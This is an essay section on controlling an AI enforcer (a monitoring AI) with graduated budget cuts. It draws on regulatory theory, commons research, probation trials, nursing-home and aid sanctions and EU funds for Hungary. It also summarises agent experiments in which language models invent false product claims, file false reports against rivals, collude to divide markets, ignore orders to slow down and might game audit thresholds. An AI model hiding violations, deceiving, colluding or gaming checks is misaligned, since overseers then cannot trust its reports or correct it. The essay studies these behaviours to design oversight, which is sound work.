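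### What stands at the top of the pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), an influential book on how governments supervise companies, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged penalties by severity in a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, where they explain the rules and try to persuade. If that fails, they send warning letters and impose civil penalties, and at the top they prosecute or revoke a company's licence. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020), the mild methods at the base are likely to work only if the regulator is able and willing to escalate to the harshest penalty.

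In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argued that an agency can speak more softly if it carries a big stick, and called such a regulator a "Benign Big Gun", but added that it also needs a range of smaller sticks. He later limited the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, citing research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues which found that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and that adding a violent wing made it less effective. He concluded that a fearsome last resort does not always make the milder steps work better. Resistance movements have little in common with budget cuts, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every pyramid needs the harshest possible sanction at the top.

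An enforcer with no substitute has little reason to believe a threat of total defunding, even though that would seem to be the last step in its pyramid of sanctions, as losing its licence is for a company.

Total defunding is better left off the schedule if funders wouldn't carry it out. If an enforcer reached that step and they did nothing, the damage could be serious, because the enforcer would then have reason to doubt the rest of the schedule. The lower steps don't need total defunding above them, since a cut of 5 or 15 units is credible by itself. In this they differ from the lower steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which depend on the top.

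The highest penalty would be a cut just below the largest credible one, together with the loss of authority in the area where the offence happened. If funders have a substitute enforcer running, they can add a further step that moves part of the budget to the substitute. As the substitute takes over more work, humans lose less by closing the original enforcer, and total defunding may eventually become credible enough to be the highest penalty again.

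An emergency stop belongs outside the pyramid, because its purpose is to prevent harm and funders may need it even for a first offence.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below is for an enforcer with a substitute that can take over one area of its work but not all of it. The percentages are illustrative, and no funder has tried them. Cuts are measured against a published baseline that rises and falls with the workload.

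| Trigger | Cut | Review date | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault with no sign of concealment, such as a software bug | None; funders order a repair | 14 days | Not needed; an unrepaired fault counts as an offence |
| First proven concealment of a violation | 5% of computing time, taken from work that can wait | 30 days | Full budget if the enforcer reports the planted violations; offence stays on record for a year |
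| Second within a year | 15%, and a person approves every shutdown it orders | 60 days | Full budget after the same test; sole power to order shutdowns returns 60 days later |
| Third within a year, or a single grave offence such as hiding all of one owner's violations | 25%, and the substitute takes over the affected area | 90 days | Half the cut at 90 days and the rest at 180, after tests; authority returns only after an independent audit |
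| Attack on the systems it guards, or surrender of its access keys | Emergency stop | Before any restart | Restart only if investigators find and remove the cause; otherwise replacement |

Suppose the baseline is 1,000 processors and an audit proves on 3 March that the enforcer hid a violation. Funders cut the enforcer to 950 processors until 2 April, when it passes the test and returns to 1,000. On 10 June they prove that it hid a violation again. Traffic has grown and the baseline is 1,100, so a 15% cut leaves the enforcer with 935 processors until 9 August. The enforcer can work out that the penalty is 165 processors, even though it has only 65 fewer than the 1,000 restored in April.

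The 25% step is below the largest credible cut on both the original curve (33%) and the estimate from the AI Security Institute's token results (27%). If protection fell in proportion to the budget, only the 5% step would be credible. Funders would then have to rely on permissions and the substitute for anything above 5%, or first give the enforcer a budget with more room to cut.

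## Tests of graduated sanctions on people and AI agents

The sample schedule assumes that a light first penalty followed by heavier ones will keep an enforcer honest at less cost than a single harsh penalty. The best-known support for this idea is *Governing the Commons* (1990), in which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. Where the arrangements had lasted, rule-breakers usually received a light penalty for a first offence and a heavier one if the offence was serious or repeated.

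### Small fines in long-lived commons

One of Ostrom's cases, studied by the political scientist Margaret McKean, is a group of Japanese villages with common land. Villagers patrolled the land as "detectives" and could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. For worse offences, the village could seize the offender's harvest and hold their tools and horse until they paid a fine. Persistent offenders risked ostracism and eventually banishment. Members of leading households once cut poles for their vegetables before the commons had opened, because they thought the headman had set the date too late. They settled the matter with a donation to the village school.

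Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule if they believe that others do. Someone who breaks it once may be in difficulty, and a small fine is enough to remind them of the rule, whereas a large one could leave them resentful and less willing to cooperate. The fine also reassures everyone else that the monitors are doing their job. It is unclear whether an AI enforcer could resent a penalty, but if funders had several enforcers, a small, public cut to one enforcer's budget might still show the others that audits work.

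In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies and found Ostrom's design principles well supported overall. The review is weaker evidence for graduated sanctions, one of those principles, because lasting commons tend to follow several of them at once. That makes it hard to tell how much graduated fines contributed, or whether strict fines would have failed.

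The fines also fell on people who used the commons. Ostrom had a separate principle for monitors, which was that they should be accountable to the users or be users themselves. Nearly all the research on graduated sanctions has the same limitation as evidence about AI enforcers, because the people or agents facing punishment are ordinary participants whom nobody relies on for protection.

In *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (2013), Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee used a mathematical model to reach the conclusion stated in the title. A simple example with enforcers shows why differences matter. Suppose nine enforcers would each gain 3 units by hiding a violation and a tenth would gain 20. Funders catch 80% of offences but also wrongly punish honest enforcers in 5% of audits. A flat cut of 27 units deters all ten, but an honest enforcer loses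 an average of 1.35 units per audit. A first cut of 5 units still deters the nine, and an honest enforcer loses an average of only 0.25. The tenth offends until funders catch it, and then faces the larger cut.

Strict punishment does better in this example if all ten enforcers would gain 20, because they would all then offend until caught under a ladder that starts at 5. It also does better if audits are always accurate, because the flat cut would then deter everyone and funders would never have to impose it.

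Experiments with people show that punishment can improve conduct and still leave the group poorer. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much money to add to a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally, so each does best by letting the others pay. Some versions also let players punish someone by spending their own money to reduce that person's earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 360 versions on 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Cutting an AI enforcer's budget could likewise reduce falsified logs and still leave its funders worse protected.

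### Short jail stays in Hawaii

The most influential test of small penalties on offenders began in Honolulu in 2004. Until then, people on probation there could fail drug tests and miss appointments many times before a judge sent them to prison, perhaps for years. Judge Steven Alm started a programme called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), in which a violation usually led promptly to a few days in jail. Alm warned probationers that every violation would have consequences, and they took frequent random drug tests.

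Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the HOPE programme in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009). They followed 493 probationers and had randomly assigned about two-thirds of them to HOPE.

| Outcome over one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
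| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

HOPE probationers also received about half as much prison time, an average of 138 days compared with 267. Smaller penalties had apparently produced better conduct at a lower cost, and funders of an AI enforcer would hope for the same from graduated cuts.

The US Department of Justice then funded a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with more than 1,500 probationers. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) found no significant overall reduction in new arrests. The four sites had implemented the programme fairly faithfully, so poor execution does not easily explain the result.

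Alm argued that HOPE depended on fair treatment and good relations between probationers and their supervisors, as well as on quick jail stays. If so, the other sites may have copied the schedule of penalties without what made people accept it. Ordinary probation may also have been stricter at those sites than in Honolulu, which would have left HOPE less to improve. Neither explanation is proven, and the larger trial should carry more weight than the first. For an enforcer, the disagreement is a reason to test a schedule in more than one setting before relying on it.

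### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

AI agents don't necessarily respond to punishment as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language-model agents in a public goods game with costly punishment. The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, the game's currency, but it didn't raise the agents' contributions at any model size. The agents often punished the wrong players, and those that contributed more received more punishment. Poor targeting, rather than indifference to penalties, may explain the result, since an agent that loses tokens for contributing has no reason to contribute more.

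*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because a platform sets the penalty in its experiment. Language models acted as merchants and wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under pressure to win sales, they invented features, such as claiming that a product was waterproof. When the researchers told them to be honest, between 63% and 80% of what they added was still false, depending on the model and the type of pressure. The platform could not check the claims, so it relied only on customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered the ratings of merchants who drew complaints, which reduced their later sales.

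The penalty followed a formula:

loss of reputation = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints, r is the merchant's current reputation between 0 and 1, c sets the overall severity and λ sets how much severity rises with reputation. If complaints stay below τ, about 7.5%, the merchant loses nothing. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong flat penalty with no tolerance. Funders could similarly ignore a number of apparent faults that an honest enforcer would produce by accident.

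λ was about 3.6, so a merchant with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with no reputation. The reason is that buyers check trusted merchants less, so fewer of their lies lead to complaints. This conflicts with Ostrom's mild first fine. An enforcer with a clean record may be the one that people check least. If its chance of being caught falls from 80% to 40%, a cut has to double to deter it equally. Funders could avoid having to choose by auditing trusted enforcers as often as the others, and then a light first penalty would be safer.

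The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Their conduct improved only when a fall in rating also triggered a short note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. With this note, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had made the most of them, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note sent at the same points did not have this effect.

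Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. Their evidence is incomplete, because a version of the note that appeared in every round also made merchants more honest when they lost nothing by lying. Part of the improvement may come from the note itself. Either way, funders should not expect an enforcer to work out why its budget has shrunk. They could tell it which offence caused the cut and ask it to review what it did.

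Even when the prompt explained in every round that false claims hurt reputation and sales, about half of the added claims were false, compared with between 6% and 31% with the note. If the note disappeared once the rating recovered, merchants went back to lying, but if it stayed in their memory, they remained more honest. Funders who show an enforcer its disciplinary record at the start of every session should therefore keep doing so after its budget has returned.

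Funders also cannot count on an agent to limit itself. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested messages that told agents to stay out of a system, to slow down or to take care. Four leading models obeyed the order to stay out in 66 of 80 trials, with compliance ranging from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to slow down, no agent said it would, and the agents ran almost as many commands as they did without any message. Some had little room to slow down; Gemini, for example, usually ran only one command. The messages were instructions with no penalty attached. Even so, funders who want to cut an enforcer's computing time by 10% should lower the quota themselves.

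### A ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions

Graduated sanctions have worked on AI agents in at least one experiment. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had language models run two competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Left alone, the firms often divided the market, each specialising in one product so that both could charge more. The researchers compared this with a written ban on collusion and a system of escalating penalties, and ran each version 90 times.

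The sanctions started with a public warning and no fine. If signs of collusion continued, the firm lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. The last step was suspension from the market for a fixed number of rounds. A firm could also earn credits by competing properly for two rounds in a row, and use them to lower its next fine.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with the ladder. Collusion fell on average for every model and pair of models tested. The written ban was unreliable, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it.

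Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so suspensions made up less than 2% of all sanctions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. The threat of suspension may still have made the fines more effective.

The largest fine took a firm's entire profit for the round but left it running, so the results don't show that small penalties were enough. An AI enforcer has no profit separate from the resources it works with, so funders could not take that much from it without also ending the protection it provides. The firms also received a notice every round explaining their status and how to recover, which may account for part of the effect, as the note did for the merchants.

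The ladder may look better than it was because the researchers judged the result by the same two measures the system used to look for signs of collusion. These were how concentrated each market was and how far each firm had specialised. A firm could have learned to keep both measures low while restricting output in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Funders who penalize an enforcer for failing an audit should therefore check its conduct afterwards with a different audit.

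### Removing false reporters or reducing their influence

The experiment closest to disciplining an AI enforcer involves agents that report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated marketing on social media, competition between chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were "good" and half "bad". Some of the bad agents had extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with a hint or an explicit order to misuse the reporting system.

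Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. At first, the platform removed an agent after a single report. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents with the bad training filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to do this, and the platform removed good agents almost as quickly as bad ones. In the fishery, where overfishing by one agent hurt everyone, agents with the bad training mostly reported real offences.

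These agents share some of an enforcer's power, since their reports can lead to another agent's removal. A false report is therefore a small version of the misconduct that funders would fear from an enforcer. Ye and Steinhardt tried two ways of punishing it, after adding a small language model to check the reports. One rule, called Backfire, removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. The other, EscRepVote, left the agent in place but gave its future reports less weight. The weight was

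(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed and f is the number it rejected.

A new agent starts with a weight of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. Its first false report cuts the weight to 1/3, so a second agent of the same weight would have to report the same target to trigger a check. After two false reports the weight is 1/6, and after three it is below 1/10. The agent can recover, but needs 6 accurate reports to make up for one false one, 18 to make up for two and 36 to make up for three.

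The escalating penalty limits how many false reports an agent can offset with accurate ones. If each false report counted the same as an accurate one, an agent could file 100 false reports among 300 and still end with its original weight. Under the escalating penalty, it could file at most 9. An enforcer that hid violations only occasionally could likewise exploit a flat penalty by doing enough honest work in between.

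The results below compare how well each rule led to the removal of violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better.

| Bad agents | Rule for false reporters | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unrelated bad advice and code | Less weight | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |
| | Removal | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Told to win at all costs | Less weight | 3.25 | 3.93 | 1.91 |
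| | Removal | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.62 |
| Also given a hint to misuse reports | Less weight | 2.43 | 4.16 | 1.77 |
| | Removal | 2.13 | 5.80 | 2.00 |
| Ordered to misuse reports | Less weight | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| | Removal | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |

The partial penalty scored higher in all six cases where nobody had suggested misusing reports, though in two of them the difference was small. Removal scored higher in all three cases where the agents had been ordered to misuse reports. An honest agent sometimes files a mistaken report, and removing it for that is wasteful. When bad agents constantly file false reports, each rejected report is good evidence against them, and removal gets rid of them quickly. This fits the earlier reasoning about mistakes and suggests that funders should treat an enforcer that abuses its powers at every opportunity more harshly than one with a few doubtful reports.

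The comparison has three limits. The two rules differ in more than severity, because EscRepVote also uses an agent's record to decide which reports to check. The scores measure which agents the platform removed, so they don't show whether the threat of either penalty made any agent behave better. And the platform lost nothing by removing an agent, whereas funders who remove an AI enforcer lose its protection.

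The penalty for breaking the rules themselves was always removal. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that slowing agents down or temporarily suspending them could reduce the harm from mistakes but might weaken deterrence, and they call this trade-off an open question. No published experiment appears to have answered it by comparing partial and total penalties for the same offence in language-model agents, with all else equal.

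The graduated sanctions proposed in Johnson's rules remain untested. The rules as a whole performed better than simple majority voting in a simulation with 100 agents, and keeping votes secret until everyone had voted contributed most to the improvement.

Funders who let AI agents decide on penalties might also find them reluctant to impose the harshest one. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The laws could fine members for overfishing or remove them from the group. The agents readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them, even when doing so would have saved the group. Different instructions could change this. The agents were also voting to save a failing fishery, and might be less hesitant to remove a member that had cheated.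 Still, an enforcer might reasonably doubt that a panel of AI agents would approve its total defunding.

### Separating size from certainty and speed

HOPE made penalties smaller, more certain and faster at the same time. If its first results were real, they would show that a small penalty can work when it comes quickly and almost every time, but not that making a penalty smaller improves conduct.

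A simulation of pricing algorithms by Chica and colleagues (2024), which Idowu and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing the effect of a penalty's size alone. The algorithms learned by trial and error and tended to settle on high prices. The researchers penalized any firm that charged more than the market average, and varied the size of the penalty while keeping this trigger constant. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and approached zero when it was large. These algorithms were much simpler than language models, and they didn't need to understand the penalty because it entered directly into what they learned.

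Small penalties appeal to funders mainly because funders lose little enough from each one to impose it every time. In the earlier worked example, an enforcer loses an average of 8 units per offence whether funders cut 10 units 80% of the time or 40 units 20% of the time. Both policies deter it equally if it cares only about its average loss, but humans lose more protection under the second. Each cut of 10 units reduces their protection by 0.9, or about 0.7 per offence on average, while each cut of 40 reduces it by 7.2, or about 1.4 per offence. The larger cut would not be credible, because the 7.2 that humans lose each time is more than the 5 they expect to gain from better conduct.

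How soon a cut follows the offence may matter for two reasons. An enforcer might care less about later losses. If it valued each month's budget 10% less than the previous month's, a three-month delay would reduce the effect of a cut by about 27%. An enforcer may also fail to connect a late cut with the offence, especially if it has no memory of what it did. Funders could solve the second problem by attaching the evidence to the notice of the cut, even if the audit took months.

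An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers might reward language-model monitors with computing time for spotting planted violations, and give them some reason to hide a few. They could then randomly assign the monitors to twelve groups that differ in the penalty for hiding a violation (10%, 30% or all of the monitor's computing time), the chance of detection (30% or 90%) and the delay before the penalty (none or ten rounds). They would explain each monitor's penalties in the same way and send the same note after every cut. They would need to count both the violations that monitors hid and those that nobody caught while a monitor had less computing time, because a penalty that made monitors honest could still leave more violations undetected.

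## Withholding part of the money: nursing homes, foreign aid and EU funds

Nobody has run such an experiment, but governments have often had to choose between cutting off an organisation they fund and withholding part of its money. American regilators have faced this choice with nursing homes that neglect residents, aid donors with governments that break their promises, and the European Union with Hungary. None of these recipients was an AI system or had the job of catching offenders, so the three cases are better evidence of how funders behave than of how an enforcer would respond.

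### Nursing homes that improved and relapsed

Most American nursing homes depend on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes. The harshest federal sanction, called termination, excludes a home from both. A home that loses this income usually has to close, and its residents have to move, which can harm people who are frail or confused. There may also be no other home nearby. Because termination could hurt the residents it was meant to protect, regulators were reluctant to use it.

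The Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 gave regulators smaller sanctions, including fines of up to $10,000 a day and denial of payment for new admissions. Under a denial of payment, Medicare and Medicaid keep paying for existing residents but pay nothing for those who arrive while the sanction lasts. The home loses income, but no resident has to leave. Payment resumes only from the date the home meets the standards again, so the home cannot recover what it lost.

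Funders could do something similar with an AI enforcer by sending new customers to a rival while the offender continues to protect its existing ones. Humans would lose very little protection if the rival had room for the new customers. The sanction would deter the enforcer only if the enforcer, or the company that built it, wanted to grow.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed the smaller sanctions in *Additional Steps Needed to Strengthen Enforcement of Federal Quality Standards* (1999). It reported that more than a quarter of the country's roughly 17,000 nursing homes had deficiencies that had harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. About 40% of those homes had repeated serious deficiencies. Homes could usually avoid a sanction by correcting the fault within a grace period, so the threat did little to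 stop them from lapsing again.

GAO's *Efforts to Strengthen Federal Enforcement Have Not Deterred Some Homes from Repeatedly Harming Residents* (2007) covers 63 nursing homes with a history of serious problems. Between 2000 and 2005, regulators terminated only two of them for poor care, although they often imposed fines and denials of payment. Almost half the homes kept moving in and out of compliance, and 19 did so at least four times.

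The smaller sanctions were often weaker in practice than on paper. For faults that did not put residents in immediate danger, regulators could fine a home up to $3,000 a day, but the median fine was between $350 and $500. A home that saved $600 a day by employing too few nurses would still have saved money after paying a fine of that size. For more than half of the denials of payment, homes had three months to correct the fault first. GAO also found no record of any sanction for about 22% of the homes that met the criteria for an immediate one.

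Nursing homes did not have to pay a fine until they had exhausted their appeals, which could take years. In 2010, Congress allowed regulators to collect the money earlier and hold it in a separate account until the appeal ended. Funders of an enforcer could likewise impose a cut while an appeal is pending.

GAO chose homes with bad records, so its results do not describe nursing homes in general. It also could not observe how the same homes would have behaved without sanctions. Still, the relapses show that a home can correct a fault to escape a penalty without making a lasting change. An enforcer might likewise stop hiding violations until its review date and then start again.

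### Aid that donors suspended and resumed

A donor can punish a government by ending all its aid, but Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry (2024), in *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions*, found broad agreement in their review of the research that donors rarely withdraw aid, and are less likely to enforce their conditions when the recipient matters to them politically or economically. They distinguish a withdrawal, which is permanent, from a suspension, after which aid may resume. A suspension hints that the donor would rather not end the relationship, and might resume payments even if the recipient has not met the conditions.

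The economist Jakob Svensson found a similar weakness in the World Bank's lending. In *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?* (2003), he reported no link between how far governments carried out the reforms they had promised and how much of the agreed money they received. He attributed this to donors setting money aside for a particular country in advance. If that country fails to reform, the officials in charge have no better use for the money, so they pay it out anyway.

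Svensson proposed that donors set aside one sum for a group of countries and divide it according to their performance. An official who was lenient with one country would then have to take money from another that had done better. Comparing countries would also help donors separate poor effort from bad luck that affected all of them, such as a fall in export prices. Funders who move budget between rival enforcers would have the same two advantages, provided the enforcers do comparable work and do not collude.

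American policy offers some evidence in the other direction. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* examined 192 cases between 1960 and 2010 in which the United States threatened another country with sanctions for political reasons. Countries that received more American aid were more likely to give in, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them if they refused. Of the 103 cases in which sanctions followed, 80 included cuts in aid. The study's explanation is that cutting aid saves the donor money, whereas cutting trade hurts its own companies.

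The two findings can both be true, because Svensson looked at loans whose conditions were a routine part of the agreement, while the American cases began with a government that cared enough to issue a threat. An AI enforcer's funders might be in either position. Officials would have a reason to overlook offences if their department had already received money for the enforcer and would look bad for not spending it. But cutting an enforcer's budget also removes protection from the people who decide on the cut, so they would lose more than they would by cutting most foreign aid.

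Donors who want a partial sanction often withhold budget support, which is money paid directly into a government's budget. Cheeseman and colleagues report that donors suspend it more readily than other aid. Voters at home dislike it because it gives recipients so much freedom in how they spend it, and donors pay it in large instalments that are easy to stop. In 2012, after $11 million in donor funds disappeared from an account held by the Ugandan prime minister's office, donors cut $300 million in budget support. They suspended only $100 million over the country's law against homosexuality. Donors seem to punish corruption more readily than human rights abuses, partly because taxpayers resent stolen money.

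Some partial cuts have been followed by major reforms. Donors cut a quarter of their aid to Malawi between 1992 and 1994 to press for democracy, according to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*. The currency lost value, the economy shrank by 7.3% in a year, and the government gave up one-party rule. Kenya's government also reluctantly accepted multiparty elections after donors suspended aid. Many citizens in both countries wanted the same change, so the cuts were not the only cause. These cases also show how much a partial cut can harm people who had no part in the offence.

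Other governments did not give in when aid was suspended. The European Union suspended aid to Ethiopia's government in January 2021 over its conduct in the war in Tigray, but Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed did not change course. Cheeseman and colleagues find that suspensions are least likely to work on governments that face no real opposition at home or can turn to another donor. A government can also win support by presenting a suspension as foreign interference.

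Donors have also paid repeatedly for reforms that did not last. The economist Paul Collier has described how Kenya's government promised the World Bank the same reform several times over 15 years and received aid each time. In 2014 a Ugandan court struck down a law against homosexuality because parliament had passed it without enough members present, and in 2023 parliament passed a harsher one. The World Bank then stopped approving new projects in Uganda but continued existing ones, much as a denial of payment for new admissions leaves funding for a nursing home's current residents in place. In 2025, with the law still in force, the Bank announced that it would resume new lending because it was satisfied with safeguards for people affected by its projects.

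Researchers know less about aid threats than these examples suggest. A government that gives way to a private threat may never appear in the data, because neither side has to announce it. Donors also cut aid to save money or pursue other priorities, and outsiders cannot always tell these cuts from sanctions. Cheeseman and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether targeted suspensions work better than general ones. Funders of an AI enforcer would want to know almost the same thing.

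### Hungary's vote and Hungary's money

The European Union's harshest penalty for a member state is to suspend its vote under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. The European Parliament started this procedure against Hungary in September 2018, eight years into Viktor Orbán's government, citing threats to judicial independence, press freedom and other rights. Before the vote can be suspended, all the other member states must agree that the country has committed a serious and persistent breach, so a single ally can block the penalty, as Poland's government at the time had promised to do. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) notes that suspending Hungary's vote was never politically realistic. By October 2026, the procedure was still open and had produced no sanction.

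Since 2021, the EU has had a second tool, the conditionality regulation, which allows it to withhold money when breaches of the rule of law endanger its budget. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a measure, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approves it by a qualified majority, so a few allies of the targeted country cannot block it. The Commission formally notified Hungary in April 2022, and the Council acted within eight months.

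The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) identified serious weaknesses in how Hungary awarded public contracts, including an unusually high share of tenders with a single bidder. It therefore applied the cut to three programmes, for the environment, transport and regional development, that spent an estimated 85% to 90% of their money through public contracts. Hungary had proposed 17 remedies, among them a new Integrity Authority to detect misuse of EU funds, but many details remained unsettled.

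The Commission wanted to suspend €7.5 billion. Agence Europe reported that Germany, France and Italy were among the countries that asked the Commission for an updated assessment before deciding. The Council then settled on €6.3 billion, or 55% of the three programmes' funding, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. Daniel Freund, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Breakthrough in the rule of law conditionality procedure against Hungary* that the reduction was part of a larger deal. Hungary dropped its vetoes of an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. An enforcer that could delay something its funders urgently needed might bargain down a cut in the same way.

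The EU withheld much more under other rules. It blocked nearly all of Hungary's €21.9 billion in regional, fisheries and home affairs funding for 2021 to 2027 because of concerns about the country's courts. Hungary also had to meet 27 conditions, called "super milestones", before it could claim its regular payments from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Euronews (2023) put the total frozen since December 2022 at more than €30 billion.

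In 2023 the Orbán government responded to part of this pressure by strengthening the judges' own council and stopping public authorities from challenging final court judgments before the Constitutional Court. On 13 December the Commission decided that these changes met its conditions on judicial independence and allowed Hungary to claim up to €10.2 billion. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Hungary* (2023) explains that €11.7 billion in the same funds remained suspended. This included the €6.3 billion, which stayed suspended because Hungary had not formally notified any new remedies for corruption.

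The Commission unblocked the money the day before a summit at which Hungary had said it would tie its position on Ukraine to its EU funds, Portfolio reported in *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). At the summit, Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. The four main groups in the European Parliament had asked the Commission to wait at least until Hungarian judges had finished electing their new council in January. In *Transparency International EU deplores EU Commission decision to unfreeze EU funds* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2023), the anti-corruption group said Hungary had not shown it took reform seriously.

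Hungary had passed real reforms, so the timing does not prove that the Commission traded money for a vote. The Commission also said it would keep monitoring the reforms and could block the funding again, according to a Council document. But it gave up much of its leverage before anyone could see how the new rules worked in practice.

Hungary made the anti-corruption reforms only after its government changed. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in the 12 April 2026 election, and by 29 May Magyar and the Commission had agreed on terms for releasing the frozen money (Pala, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, 2026). The new government then joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and gave the Integrity Authority more power. It says it amended more than 100 pieces of legislation (Xinhua, *Hungary regains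 access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026).

Hungary notified its remedies on 9 September. Two weeks later the Commission proposed lifting the 2022 measures, and the Council agreed on 13 October. By then only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion was left. Hungary could have recovered the whole amount by fixing the problems within two years, after which part of the money began to lapse. Portfolio attributes the missing €2.1 billion to funds that Hungary had lost or reallocated.

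The table shows what had happened to the main sums by 20 November 2026.

| Money | Why the EU withheld it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| €6.3 billion for three programmes | Corruption and public contracts | €4.2 billion released in October 2026; the rest lost or reallocated |
| €10.2 billion in regional and other funds | Judicial independence | Open to claims since December 2023 |
| Up to €10 billion from the recovery fund | Milestones on corruption, the courts and other reforms | Nearly all conditions met; payment awaiting final approval |
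| About €2.2 billion in regional funds | Academic freedom | Still blocked |

The EU also continued to withhold smaller sums over Hungary's laws on child protection and asylum.

The EU recovery fund allows for proportionate penalties. The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* reports that the Commission found Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones and targets, missing only an interim report on how well certain tax rules worked. The Commission could reduce the payment for that one failure instead of refusing all €10 billion. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that officials expected the reduction to be "minimal".

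### How funders weaken their own cuts

Once funders have imposed a cut, they have a reason to end it early, because they have less protection each day it lasts. Suppose they cut 150 processors from an enforcer's baseline of 1,000 for 60 days after a second offence, and after 20 days the enforcer promises to behave. Continuing the cut for the remaining 40 days would mainly make future threats believable, while the loss of protection is immediate. If the enforcer expects its funders to give in at that point, it will treat the penalty as a 20-day cut from the start.

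A second funder can also weaken the penalty. If another agency lends the enforcer 100 processors during the cut, the enforcer loses only 50. The full penalty would have taken away 9,000 processor-days (150 processors for 60 days). With the loan and the early release, the enforcer loses only 1,000 (50 processors for 20 days), about a ninth of the announced penalty.

Hungary had a second channel of this kind in 2023, when it asked for an advance of €920 million from the recovery fund for energy projects, 85% of it in loans. The European Commission explained that the super milestones did not apply to such advances, although Hungary would have to repay the money if it never qualified for a regular payment. The same rules applied to every member state, but they let Hungary receive some money from a fund that was otherwise closed to it.

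A donor that redirects aid from a government to charities can protect the public while still penalizing the government, which loses control of the money. The penalty is weaker if the charities pay for services that the government would otherwise have had to fund. Likewise, transferring an AI enforcer's budget to a rival keeps the penalty intact, but letting another agency refill the budget reduces it.

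Paying out the withheld money later also weakens a cut. If money is worth 5% less to the recipient for each year of delay, a funder that withholds €1 billion for four years and then pays all of it imposes a penalty of less than €200 million. The EU's deadlines made the penalty larger, because Hungary permanently lost part of the money. However, money that has lapsed no longer gives anyone a reason to improve, and Magyar's government had to do without funds that its predecessor had lost. An updated AI enforcer could likewise inherit a cut imposed on an earlier version, which would be pointless if its developers had already removed the fault.

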